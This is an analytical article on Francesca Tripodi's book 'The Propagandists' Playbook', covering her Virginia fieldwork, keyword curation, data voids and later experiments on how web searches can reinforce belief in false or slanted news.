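# Francesca Tripodi's "The Propagandists' Playbook": how search engines can be used to spread political propaganda

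## The book, its fieldwork and its argument in outline

*The Propagandists' Playbook* is a book by the sociologist Francesca Bolla Tripodi about how American conservatives in politics and the media shape what their audiences find when they search for information online. Yale University Press published it in August 2022 with the subtitle *How Conservative Elites Manipulate Search and Threaten Democracy*. The book draws on ethnographic fieldwork from 2017, when Tripodi followed two Republican groups in Virginia through that year's election for governor. It also draws on an analysis of search results, video labels and the history of conservative broadcasting.

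Tripodi argues that conservative voters search in good faith, and that conservative elites (her term for the politicians, pundits and media organizations on that side) supply both the phrases these voters type and the pages they find. A member of Congress or a television host mentions an unfamiliar name. Listeners who distrust the mainstream press look it up and find mostly articles and videos that friendly outlets have already published. They then take the agreement among those pages for independent confirmation. Lanuza (2023), in *Francesca Bolla Tripodi, The Propagandists’ Playbook*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, reads this as a correction to the common picture of conservative voters as passive dupes, but wanted a clearer account of who the elites are.

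In *SILS Assistant Professor Francesca Tripodi Publishes New Research*, the UNC School of Information and Library Science's announcement of the book, Tripodi described a desire for information "weaponized by people who know exactly what they're doing". This charge against the suppliers concerns their intent as well as their technique, and observing voters cannot establish it.

### From the 2018 report to the book

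Tripodi earned her doctorate at the University of Virginia in 2017 and did the fieldwork as a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. The institute published her first account of the fieldwork, *Searching for Alternative Facts*, in 2018. In 2019, when she was a professor at James Madison University, she testified twice before the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was hearing complaints that technology companies suppress conservative views. She is now an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to IPIE's profile *Francesca Tripodi*.

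Most of the 2018 report describes searchers' rituals, how they read the news and how they use Google. Only the last part covers a supplier of content, PragerU, which makes conservative videos. Tripodi wrote in her conclusion that the evidence "only scratches the surface" of Google's role, and she called for more research on YouTube and on alternative media networks. In the book, she does some of that research herself. She worked with a data scientist who collected the labels that YouTube channels attach to their videos, and she added a longer history of conservative media.

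### The fieldwork

In the appendix to the report, Tripodi describes hundreds of hours of observation between May 2017 and January 2018. She studied a chapter of the National Federation of Republican Women and a college Republican group, based in two fast-growing cities of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 people surrounded by miles of rural road. She attended their meetings, fundraisers, debate-watching parties, backyard barbecues, Bible studies, church services and phone banks. Over the year she recited the Pledge of Allegiance seventeen times, once to an animated flag on a member's phone because nobody had brought a real one.

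She also spoke with 30 people, 14 men and 16 women, in interviews or focus groups. The appendix gives their ages as 18 to 70, although Tripodi quotes a retired banker in his late seventies. Each interview lasted one to two hours. She then connected with the interviewees on Facebook, using an account made for the project, to see which stories they shared and what news Facebook recommended to someone with such friends. She also followed the same media as they did, including *Fox and Friends*, Breitbart, Rush Limbaugh, *The Daily Wire* and PragerU.

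Tripodi also gathered material outside the two groups. On June 13, 2017, the day of the primary for governor, she spoke to hundreds of voters as they left the polls and asked how they had learned about the candidate they had just chosen. She repeatedly heard "I Googled it," and after five such answers in a row she began asking what people meant. She also observed three rallies in Charlottesville, where the removal of Confederate statues was in dispute: a torch-lit rally that the white nationalist Richard Spencer organized in May, a Ku Klux Klan rally in July, and Unite the Right on August 12. Salon's *How the right is winning the hashtag wars* (2022) quotes a passage from the book in which she writes that she "had no intention of studying extremism" and did not expect to witness the violence of that day.

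The election took place in November 2017. Some copies of the publisher's blurb, including the one on Open Road Media's page for *The Propagandists' Playbook*, wrongly give the year as 2018. The book's page at Tripodi's research center at North Carolina has the correct date.

Tripodi analyzed her notes and transcripts using grounded theory, a method in which the researcher starts without a fixed hypothesis, marks recurring phrases and ideas, groups them into categories, and then rereads the material with those categories in mind. This suits a study of how people understand their own habits. A questionnaire can establish how many people use Google to check the news, but the researcher would have to know in advance what to ask, and Tripodi found that many voters could not make sense of her follow-up question about what they did after typing in a candidate's name.

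Tripodi had no comparison group of liberals, so the fieldwork cannot establish that conservatives search differently from anyone else. Her sample was also not representative. The interviewees were members or affiliates of the two groups, or people she met at related events, in one part of one state. The settings were almost entirely white, and all but one of the interviewees had finished college or were still enrolled. All of the interviewees called themselves conservative, but only one had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primary (Ted Cruz was the favorite). People who spend their evenings phoning voters probably also follow politics more closely than most Republicans do.

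Tripodi argues that her findings apply beyond the people she met, and points to similar language from Cruz, Mike Pence and Justice Neil Gorsuch. The parallel is real, but speeches by prominent politicians don't show how many voters check the news the way her interviewees described. She also concedes that some interviewees may never have gone back to the original speeches and documents they talked about consulting. She thinks their descriptions matter anyway because they reveal whom people trust, but the descriptions are weaker evidence of behavior than a record of what people read.

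Tripodi writes that by the end of the study she could no longer tell PragerU's positions from those of her interviewees, and she concludes that PragerU's messaging works. She may be right, but people who already think the press is dishonest will also enjoy hearing it in a video. Without knowing what the interviewees believed before they first watched PragerU, nobody can tell whether the videos changed their views or appealed to them because they already agreed.

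The book compares producers of content on the left and right. Tripodi told Salon that she and a data scientist looked at the ten largest YouTube channels on each side and at how their creators labelled the videos. Her claim that the left does not use these techniques to the same extent rests on this kind of evidence, which does not show whether liberal voters search more carefully than conservative ones.

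### How a search engine matches a query to pages

A search engine answers queries from a stored index of web pages rather than searching the live web each time. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* explains that programs called crawlers explore the web continuously, mostly by following links from pages they have already visited, and that the company adds what they find to its index. When someone types a query, software finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by many signals, such as the words on a page and the links to it from other sites. The full formula is secret. In July 2019, Tripodi testified to senators that Google also records which words people search for, which links they click and how long they stay on a page, and that the behavior of earlier searchers affects what later ones see.

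Her main point to the committee was simpler, and the rest of the book's argument depends on it. Public complaints about bias in search focus on the results, but Tripodi had argued in April that the search terms do more to determine what a person sees. People searching for the same subject may use different words for it and so find different pages. Lesage gives the example of "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" in *The last word* (2022), an essay on the book for the film and media journal *Jump Cut*.

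Search engine optimization (SEO) means writing and labelling web content so that search engines rank it higher for chosen queries. Most SEO is legitimate. Google itself advises site owners to consider the different words readers might search for, such as "charcuterie" and "cheese board", and to write with both in mind. Marketers have used SEO since Google's early days. Tripodi claims that conservative media producers skillfully do the same with political vocabulary.

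Tripodi gives metadata tags a large place in her account. These are labels that a creator attaches to a page or video to tell software what it is about, and viewers usually don't see them. Tripodi described Google to the senators as a system that reads such tags and matches them to the searcher's keywords. Taken literally, that overstates their importance. Google tells site owners not to bother with the keywords meta tag, the traditional hidden label on a web page, because Google Search does not use it. According to Google's help page *Add tags to your YouTube videos*, tags play "a minimal role" in whether viewers discover a video, except where people often misspell the subject, and the title, thumbnail and description matter more.

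This guidance describes Google's current systems, and YouTube may have worked somewhat differently when Tripodi collected her data. Her broader argument about keywords still holds, because titles and descriptions are also metadata, and a producer who wants to appear under a given phrase can put it there. But the correction does mean that a count of tags is poor evidence that the tags attracted an audience, though it remains decent evidence of the audience a producer hoped to reach.

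### The seven steps

Tripodi arranges the book as seven steps, each with a chapter title in the form of an instruction to a would-be propagandist:

1. Know your audience: politicians and pundits learn which values their listeners share and build their messages on them.
2. Build a network: radio, television, websites, video channels and local gatherings pass the same stories back and forth.
3. Engage in their form of media literacy: broadcasters invite people to examine the original words of a text for themselves, a habit that Tripodi traces to Protestant Bible study and calls scriptural inference.
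4. Understand how information flows: propagandists know that the words of a query drive its results, while many searchers take Google for a neutral judge.
5. Set the traps: they choose or invent phrases, fill the search results for those phrases with their own material, and then say the phrases in public.
6. Make old ideas seem new: old discriminatory arguments come back under new labels and from new speakers.
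7. Close the loop: they tell people to go and look it up, so that audiences feel they have discovered the message on their own.

The steps are Tripodi's way of organizing what she observed, not something she found in an existing manual. Most of them are ordinary on their own. Every campaign tries to know its audience, and Tripodi agrees that anyone can use SEO. She objects to the combination, in which the people who urge an audience to check a story have also written most of what the audience will find.

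The first step rests on what Tripodi calls the five F's of conservatism: faith, family, firearms, the armed forces (which she takes to include the police) and a free market. She told Salon that when she asked people what they meant by "conservatism", they kept naming these five things, and that the same five ran through the news they read. Her 2018 report summed up her interviewees' conservatism as "faith, family, the Constitution, and national security". The book drops the Constitution, replaces national security with the armed forces, and adds firearms and the free market. The free market had been in the fieldwork from the start, since members recited the Virginia Republican Creed at their gatherings. The creed opens with praise of free enterprise and goes on to a strong national defense and faith in God.

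The list is useful to a propagandist because a story that touches one of the five F's will interest people who otherwise have little in common. Lanuza says politicians and pundits use the F's to draw scattered individuals into one conversation. The list is only as general a definition of American conservatism as Tripodi's interviews allow. She also drew it partly from the media her interviewees followed, so the match between those media and their values is to some degree built in, and testing it would require a new group of conservatives.

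The network in the second step is older than the internet. Tripodi traces it from early radio through the growth of television preaching in the 1980s and 1990s and the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule that had required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues. She told Salon that two messages stayed much the same throughout: that the left is dangerous, and that the press works with the left and should not be trusted. She calls this network the right-wing information ecosystem. Lanuza explains that Tripodi prefers "information" to the more usual "media" because the network also includes churches, schools and community meetings, where people often first hear what they later look up.

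## Why "doing your own research" can confirm what people already believe

Scriptural inference, the habit behind the third of the seven steps, was common among the conservatives Tripodi met. They compared the original words of a speech or law with what journalists had written about it. She argues that this habit leads people who distrust the press to trust Google.

### Scriptural inference

Tripodi saw this method at a Bible study in a Virginia megachurch, which she attended with a member of the college Republican group. About thirty people spent an hour discussing some twenty lines of scripture and applying the lessons to their own lives. The pastor encouraged them to approach the new tax reform bill the same way, by reading its text instead of relying on press coverage. He picked out a few lines, and the group discussed how the changes could help an employee of a large organization and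 harm a local farmer. He also insisted that they read the bill themselves at home and do their own research on its effects.

People check coverage of a speech in much the same way. They start with a recording or transcript, then read the coverage and treat any mismatch as evidence against the reporter. Andrew, a congressional staffer (Tripodi changed all the names), had concluded that all news outlets lie in some way. He said he tries to hear an event live or find a transcript "without any commentary" before he looks at anyone else's account. Hannah, a lawyer, used this test on reports that Trump had praised white supremacists after the violence in Charlottesville. She had not heard him say those words, so she decided that the press had taken a snippet and twisted it.

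Checking the original text is a good way to catch a misquotation. It is less useful for deciding what a speaker meant or what a law will do, and it doesn't work when there is no public text. College students told Tripodi that the investigation into Trump's campaign and Russia was "fake news" because they had no original documents to check it against. Investigative reporters often write about things that someone has kept out of the public record, so readers who demand the original will tend to dismiss their reporting.

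Tripodi calls scriptural inference a form of media literacy because it uses the skills that media literacy teachers recommend. Her interviewees consulted many sources, asked who had written a story, and looked for inconsistencies. Ezekiel, a student, listened to both the conservative host Ben Shapiro and *Pod Save America*, a podcast by former aides to President Obama. Sam, whose family sold Confederate memorabilia, followed CNN, Al Jazeera, and the conspiracy site Infowars, and readily admitted that much of what Infowars published was "wacky".

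After the 2016 election, some journalists blamed Trump's victory on fake news and called for more media literacy among conservatives. Tripodi objects that this explanation treats voters as "cultural dopes", a term she takes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. For it to work, people would have to read a false story, believe it entirely and vote because of it. The people she observed already doubted much of what they read and had built their own case for supporting Trump, so more lessons in doubting and checking would teach them to do what they were already doing.

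Tripodi's objection to the "duped voter" is persuasive about her interviewees. But some kinds of media literacy might still help them, because they doubted some things more than others. Hannah acknowledged that Fox News was biased but trusted it more because she thought it didn't twist the president's words. Kayla, a student, said that when she found a fact that might change her opinion, she would search for it again to see whether someone was deceiving her. Tripodi also points out that people who questioned every journalist seldom asked how Google had chosen their results, so teaching them about search engines would be different from telling them to check the news.

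### Google as a fact-checker

Tripodi asked interviewees how they did their own research, and all of them started with a Google query. Several gave special weight to the first few results. Phoebe read the top three to five articles because she assumed they were the most clicked or came from the most popular outlets. Sean, who had organized a student group for Trump, described the results as a consensus and looked for points the top pages agreed on. Silas said he would remember the first information he saw and assume it was true. Sometimes he read only the box of facts that Google displays with its results.

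A high rank does not make a page accurate. Comparing several pages, as Sean does, is sensible if the pages are independent, but their agreement proves very little if the wording of the query has already selected pages from one side. Sarah, a business owner, admitted that her searches rarely produced another point of view and sometimes returned only what she had already read on Twitter. She took this as support for what she believed.

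Campaign workers relied on Google too. At a phone bank for Ed Gillespie, the Republican candidate for governor, the script included the accusation that his Democratic opponent, Ralph Northam, had approved $1.4 million of taxpayers' money for a fake Chinese company. When Tripodi asked the organizer for evidence she could send to doubtful voters, he was flustered and told her they could "Google it!"

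### The searches of January 25, 2018

Tripodi did so, and used the accusation for one of two pairs of searches she ran on January 25, 2018. The other pair concerned the National Football League. Trump had called on teams to fire players who knelt during the national anthem, and news outlets were debating whether the league had lost viewers because of the protests.

| Query | What came back |
|---|---|
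| "NFL ratings down" | Top headlines all indicating that viewership had fallen; Fox News linked the fall to the protests |
| "NFL ratings up" | Headlines claiming that fans still supported the league despite Trump's remarks |
| "Northam fake Chinese company" | A local newspaper article, articles on who was behind the advertisement, and a FactCheck.org page on what it left out |
| The same query with "$1.4 million" added | Republican-leaning pages |

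In April 2019, Tripodi described the last search in more detail to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The top result was an opinion piece by the Republican Governors Association, and the second was an op-ed by a conservative politician. The results also included Americans for Prosperity, the conservative group that had paid for the advertisement, followed by a forum post claiming that Democrats were importing "millions of brown people" to dilute white votes.

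The football searches are the weaker pair. "Up" and "down" are opposite claims, so a system that matches words will unsurprisingly find headlines for each. Tripodi describes the second set as liberal, but whether an audience grew or shrank is a question of fact, and the searches don't settle it. The Northam pair is more interesting because the added search term, a sum of money, doesn't imply a political view in itself. A careful person checking the advertisement would naturally include the figure, since it is the most specific part of the claim. But Gillespie and his allies had repeated that figure, so including it brought up their pages and pushed out the fact-check, which made the results more one-sided than those of a search that followed the advertisement's wording less closely.

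Tripodi acknowledges that her test was limited. She did not control for her own search history, and her interviewees might have seen different results. She also typed the queries herself, on one day, more than two months after the election, so her results cannot establish what a Virginia voter found in October. Since some interviewees may never have read the originals they cited, she cannot be sure how many would have typed the exact phrases. The searches show that a small change of wording can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

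### The IKEA effect

People may also hold on to what they find because they found it themselves. Tripodi explained this idea in November 2022 in *The problem with 'Do your own research'*, an episode of the journalist Bob Sullivan's podcast. Business scholars have found that people value furniture more when they have assembled it, which they call the IKEA effect, and Tripodi applies the same idea to information. She connects it to the same Protestant tradition as scriptural inference.

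Tripodi compares the search to a scavenger hunt in which someone else has laid the trail and the searcher takes credit for the discovery. A person might see a claim on Twitter, look it up on Google, and find material by the same people who posted it. After putting in some effort, the searcher now believes that a second source has confirmed the claim.

It is plausible that the effort of searching makes people hold their conclusions more firmly, but Tripodi's fieldwork in Virginia could not test this. Her interviews can show that people took pride in doing their own research, but not whether that effort affected their beliefs separately from what they read. A test would need to compare people who found a set of pages by searching with people who were given the same pages, and measure how firmly each group held its conclusion.

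### Experiments on false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether searching helps people recognize a false story. The researchers ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day they took the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, both liberal and conservative, and asked participants whether each article's central claim was true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct answer.

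| Experiment | Design | Increase in probability of rating a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One random group searched, another did not; articles under 48 hours old | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people judged an article before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Experiment 2 repeated with new people, months after publication | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Before and after searching, with articles about COVID-19 only | 6.7 points |
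| 5 | One group searched Google with a browser plug-in recording the results, another did not search | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article switched to calling it false.

The fifth experiment suggests why. Searchers became more likely to believe a false article if at least a tenth of their links came from news sites that the rating company NewsGuard considered unreliable. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe it than people who hadn't searched. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because participants' own queries affected which results they saw, but data on those queries supports the same explanation. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77%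 of searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% for other queries. For an article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches with the full phrase returned at least one unreliable result, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none. The participants' queries followed the same pattern as the Northam searches.

The results support Tripodi's claim that an honest attempt to check a story can mislead, and that copying its wording makes this more likely. They do not show that searching confirms what people already believe. In the second experiment, searching led some people to change their correct answer of "false" to "true". Searching also increased belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sites. Aslett and colleagues therefore found a broader effect than confirmation, which is that people who look for support for a news story often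 find it and believe the story more.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the articles and told people to search, although participants in the control groups who searched unprompted were also more likely to believe false stories. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group, although those who remained in each group were similar.

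Searching can also correct mistakes. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021) reports an experiment in which, on average, searching online reduced false beliefs about Koreans, whatever the searcher's goal. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends mainly on what information is available to find.

### Prior beliefs and the choice of search terms

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested whether people's beliefs shape their queries, using 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way, if any, each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other. People's terms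 tended to match their beliefs, though the correlations were small (0.13 to 0.24).

The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had picked their search term to confirm what they thought, and excluding them hardly changed the correlation. This is good evidence for Tripodi's view that people can search in good faith and still ask a slanted question.

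Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups came away with different beliefs on all six topics, with gaps ranging from 0.29 standard deviations on crime rates to 1.39 on nuclear energy. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come from the searches and not from earlier opinions. To check that the phrases alone weren't responsible, they told another set of people that they were seeing results for different phrases about caffeine, but showed them all the same page. These people's beliefs did not differ by phrase.

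These studies also show that people don't need to feel they have discovered something for one-sided information to persuade them. Participants changed their minds after using phrases that someone else had chosen. In a further study, they only read an answer from an early version of ChatGPT to a slanted question, and their beliefs still moved in the direction of the question. The IKEA effect might still make the resulting belief harder to shift, but Leung and Urminsky did not test that.

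One study asked 751 people what they thought about caffeine before and after they searched for information on it. Half chose their own search terms, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 extra points after it in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The balanced query therefore weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs only modestly, so people's choice of search terms explained only a small part of why their beliefs persisted.

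Few of these topics inspire the kind of loyalty that Tripodi observed at Republican meetings. Leung and Urminsky expect broader search results to have less effect on people with strong views. Leung told Biz New Orleans, in *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, that the team was moving on to more politically charged subjects. She also wanted to find out when broader results might expose people to more inaccurate content.

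### What Google shows and what people click

Laboratory searches cannot establish how one-sided people's everyday results are. Robertson, Green and colleagues measured this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, a 2022 preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2023. They used a browser extension to save about 330,000 pages of Google results that volunteers saw during the American election seasons of 2018 and 2020. They also recorded which results people followed and which news sites they visited, however they got there.

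The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. In 2018, the average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.062 for the search results they saw, 0.106 for the results they followed, and 0.206 for all the news they visited. In 2020, the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and they chose different parts of it.

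This weakens Tripodi's larger claim, made to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that Americans "live in parallel internets" and that Google is more like a mirror than a window. For the average search in this sample, the results reflected the searcher's views poorly. Robertson and colleagues do support her view that the query matters more than any political sorting by Google, since the wording of searches and the users' demographics largely explained the small differences in what people saw. That also makes her failure to control for her own search history less worrying.

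An average over all of a person's searches could still hide a strong effect on a few of them. Most people seldom look up phrases from campaign advertisements, so those searches would barely change the average. The researchers also scored whole websites instead of individual articles, so they would have missed slanted stories on mainstream sites. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings do not let platforms like Google "off the hook".

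### Whether conservatives are different

Tripodi did not study liberals, but she argues that her findings about Google use do not depend on ideology. Experiments mostly support this. Leung and Urminsky found the link between beliefs and search queries even on unpolitical subjects such as coffee. They also found that between the 2020 election and Joe Biden's inauguration, the higher a state's Republican vote, the more its residents searched Google for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to "Biden won" or "Biden win", with a correlation of 0.53. People in Democratic states leaned toward the Biden phrases. The data cover whole states, so they reveal little about individuals, but they give no sign that only one side searches in line with its beliefs.

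Aslett and colleagues found that people whose politics matched a false article's were slightly more likely to get unreliable results when they looked it up, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect of low-quality results also did not differ significantly between people who shared the article's politics and those who didn't.

The parties differ most clearly in what people do with their search results. Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans followed more right-leaning links than independents did, even after accounting for the wording of their searches. Strong Democrats showed no consistent tendency toward left-leaning links. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news than independents in both years, while strong Democrats did not. Such visits were rare, and in 2020 about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable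 news that people followed from Google.

Tripodi traces her interviewees' habit of searching for exact phrases to Bible study, an explanation more specific to conservatives. The experiments suggest a more ordinary reason, weaker digital skills. Aslett and colleagues found that people with weaker skills were more likely to paste in a headline or web address, though only about 9% of queries took that form. Copying a headline differs somewhat from looking up a phrase from a speech, and some people may do both. None of these researchers set out to compare people who attend Bible study with people who don't, so the religious explanation still rests on what Tripodi saw and heard in Virginia.

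## How chosen keywords and tags steer search results

Tripodi's interviewees often searched for words they had heard from campaigns or broadcasters. The middle steps of the playbook cover the people who supply those words. They fill a phrase's search results in advance, which Tripodi calls keyword curation, and then say the phrase in public, which she calls strategic signaling. Both work best with phrases that hardly anyone else has written about.

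### Data voids

A data void is a search term for which little or no content exists, so whoever publishes first can fill the results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. A search for the town returned mostly pages that weather, directory and land-value sites generate automatically for every place in the country. Someone who published new pages with the town's name and did a little search engine optimization could easily have reached the first page of results. On Bing, the Microsoft search engine Golebiewski worked on, less than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page.

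Breaking news can suddenly open a void. On November 5, 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. As far as boyd (2019), in *The Fragmentation of Truth*, could tell from Google and Bing records, nobody had searched for the town in the previous two years, and the only pages about it were sources such as property listings and census data. Far-right groups quickly spread a claim that the killer belonged to Antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, on Twitter and Reddit, and used fake accounts to press journalists about it. A Newsweek reporter wrote a careful article about the hoax, but the headline began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" and attributed the claim to far-right media only at the end. Google cut the headline short, so for about three days people searching for the shooting saw the accusation without the attribution.

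Voids can also last for years. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and landed on the site of a white supremacist group. Almost nobody else used that phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about it and its search results became more varied, but white nationalists then started using a new phrase.

In a longer edition of their report, Golebiewski and boyd list five kinds of void. Keyword curation most resembles the kind they call strategic new terms, in which manipulators invent a term, create content around it and then get it into the news. For example, conspiracy theorists used "crisis actor" for people they accused of pretending to be survivors of school shootings, and they made many videos about it. After the Parkland shooting in 2018, the television host Anderson Cooper asked a survivor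 on air whether he was a crisis actor. People who looked up the term on YouTube found the conspiracy theorists' videos. Cooper didn't want to promote them, which shows that a speaker can prompt an audience to search for a phrase without intending to.

### The Nellie Ohr case

Tripodi's main example of a curated keyword is the name "Nellie Ohr". Ohr had been a contractor for Fusion GPS, the research firm behind the Steele dossier, a collection of allegations about Trump and Russia. Her husband, Bruce Ohr, was a senior official at the Justice Department.

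Tripodi told Salon that conservative sites published a series of articles about Ohr that linked to one another, and that many repeated the same allegations in copied text. Fox News and other larger outlets then picked up the allegations. In April 2019, Tripodi told the Senate Judiciary Committee that searching for Ohr on Google or YouTube returned only sources such as Fox News, Fox Business, the Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner. The first seven results all came from conservative outlets.

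That November, the House held impeachment hearings on whether Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate his political rivals. Devin Nunes, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, asked for Ohr to testify. His request, quoted by the blog emptywheel (2019), noted that she had told Congress that Fusion GPS used information from sources in Ukraine. Her testimony was meant to show that Trump had good reason to suspect Ukraine of working against him in 2016. On November 20, in *Opening Statement for Cooper and Hale Hearing on Impeachment*, Nunes (2019) complained that Democrats had rejected every new witness the Republicans wanted, and he began to discuss some of them. In Tripodi's account, Nunes told people in his opening remarks to pay attention to Ohr instead of the impeachment. Listeners wondered who she was, searched for her name, and found conservative pages describing an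 attempted coup against the president.

The dates support part of this account. Conservative outlets had filled the results at least seven months before the hearings, so their pages were already there when people heard the name from Nunes. But Tripodi also told Salon that the outlets had essentially created the keyword "leading up to and during" the impeachment, while her own testimony shows that the coverage began before the House opened its inquiry. The outlets were probably writing about the Russia investigation, and Nunes could then use the same articles for a different argument.

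What people found in November is less clear, because the count of seven results dates from the spring and the hearings prompted new coverage. The emptywheel post, which criticized Nunes, appeared on November 14, though it may have ranked too low for most people to notice. Tripodi also gave Salon no figures for how many people searched for Ohr after Nunes spoke. Results like these could arise without any plan if conservative editors considered Ohr an important story and other editors didn't.

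A name, like the sum of money in the Northam search, doesn't express an opinion. Searches for "Russian Collusion Delusion", another phrase in Tripodi's testimony, also returned mostly conservative pages, but anyone typing that phrase can see it is one-sided.

### Tags on YouTube

Tripodi and Alice Marwick, a communication scholar at North Carolina, described the YouTube research in a written statement to the House committee investigating the January 6 attack. According to Tripodi and Marwick, the comparison covered ten conservative channels and eight progressive ones, although Tripodi told Salon that it covered ten of each. The conservative channels more often used tags from outside their own political vocabulary:

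| Channel | How it tagged its videos |
|---|---|
| PragerU | Used "feminism" more often than "conservative", and "transgender" more often than phrases like "free market" |
| Steven Crowder | Used "liberal" or "left" more often than "conservative" or "right" |
| Jordan Peterson | Was the most likely of all the channels to use "social justice" |
| Fox News | Was 6.7 times as likely as MSNBC to use "AOC", the nickname of the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |

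Tripodi thinks conservative producers add tags to reach people who are looking for the other side's ideas. Her evidence that the left does this less is a comparison of the tags on conservative and progressive channels. She told Salon that progressive channels mostly used tags that described what was in the video.

The figures show a difference in tagging, but not whether channels chose tags strategically or simply to describe their videos. PragerU makes videos that criticize feminism, so the tag "feminism" also describes their subject. Fox News may have used "AOC" more than MSNBC because it ran more videos about her. A fairer test would compare videos on the same subject, or check whether progressive channels that criticize conservatives tag those videos "conservative". The comparison also covers only 18 or 20 large channels, so it can't represent political YouTube as a whole.

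The tags are even weaker evidence about ranking, because YouTube says it gives them little weight and Tripodi did not test how videos would rank without them. She does report some rankings. A PragerU video attacking the idea of social justice was the top YouTube result for "social justice", with more than 1.1 million views. Google's top news results for "AOC" routinely came from the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and Fox News.

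These rankings are better evidence than the tags are that conservative producers reach people who search for terms the left uses, but they don't explain how. Tripodi told senators that YouTube also considers what people watch, like, comment on and share, so the PragerU video may have ranked first because it was popular. Google's results for "AOC" may simply reflect who uses the nickname in headlines and who uses "Ocasio-Cortez". A researcher would have to publish similar videos with and without tags to isolate the tags' effect.

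### The charge that Google censors conservatives

On July 16, 2019, Senator Ted Cruz chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, *Google and Censorship through Search Engines*, on the charge that Google suppresses conservative views. The witnesses included Tripodi and Dennis Prager, the co-founder of PragerU.

In *Testimony of Karan Bhatia*, Bhatia (2019) spoke for Google, denied any political bias and cited a test by *The Economist*. The magazine predicted how often each news site would appear in unbiased results, based on its output, reach and accuracy. It then searched Google's News tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, collected 175,000 links, and found that the results matched the prediction. This is the strongest evidence Bhatia offered, but it assumes that a search engine should favor accurate sites. Someone who distrusts those who judge accuracy could accept all the figures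 and still call the results biased. Bhatia also noted that the 50 most-viewed senators' YouTube channels belonged to 25 Republicans and 25 Democrats, but this is little evidence of how Google ranks news.

Tripodi had given the committee different evidence in April, showing that searches for "conservative censorship" and "PragerU censorship" returned conservative pages arguing that the threat of censorship was real. Together with the Ohr results and PragerU's success with "social justice", these results make it hard to believe that Google suppresses conservative content in general. They don't rule out a smaller penalty, because nobody outside Google knows where the pages would otherwise have ranked.

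Some complaints are about moderation rather than search rankings. Bhatia acknowledged that YouTube's moderation systems sometimes make mistakes, and said the company reverses wrong decisions to remove a video or its advertising. A channel could rank first for a popular phrase and still have a fair complaint about one of those decisions.

### Recycled slogans

Tripodi's sixth step, making old ideas seem new, often means reusing a phrase or an accusation. She told Salon that Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a term, shows "All Lives Matter" and then "Blue Lives Matter" (a slogan in support of the police) appearing only after "Black Lives Matter", and she infers from this order that they were replies to it. The inference is sound, but replying to a famous slogan is different from filling a data void. Plenty of people were already writing about Black Lives Matter, so the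 new phrases had to compete with it for attention.

Conservatives have blamed Antifa for violence more than once. Tripodi and Marwick point to the Unite the Right rally in 2017, when white supremacists blamed Antifa for the violence and Infowars claimed that the financier George Soros had paid Antifa members to attend. After January 6, 2021, Fox News host Sean Hannity and several Republican members of Congress suggested that Antifa had joined the attack on the Capitol. Representative Matt Gaetz cited a Washington Times article that the newspaper later corrected. The FBI found no evidence for the claim, but in an April 2021 poll more than a fifth of Republican voters blamed Antifa.

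Tripodi and Marwick add that the article was still the top Google result for "Washington Times Antifa Evidence". This is weak evidence of manipulation, since the query includes the newspaper's name. A search for who had attacked the Capitol would have been a better test.

Tripodi and a research assistant found that the Trump White House's email newsletter took more than 60% of its news from right-wing media between October 2019 and December 2020.

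### Later measurements of search results

Tripodi's examples can't show how common data voids are. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They collected 1.4 million queries from links to search results that people had shared on social media, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Depending on the date, between 0.63% and 0.83% of the queries returned sites with a low average reliability score. A machine-learning model that the team trained to recognize poor results gave a similar range, from 0.44% to 1.16%.

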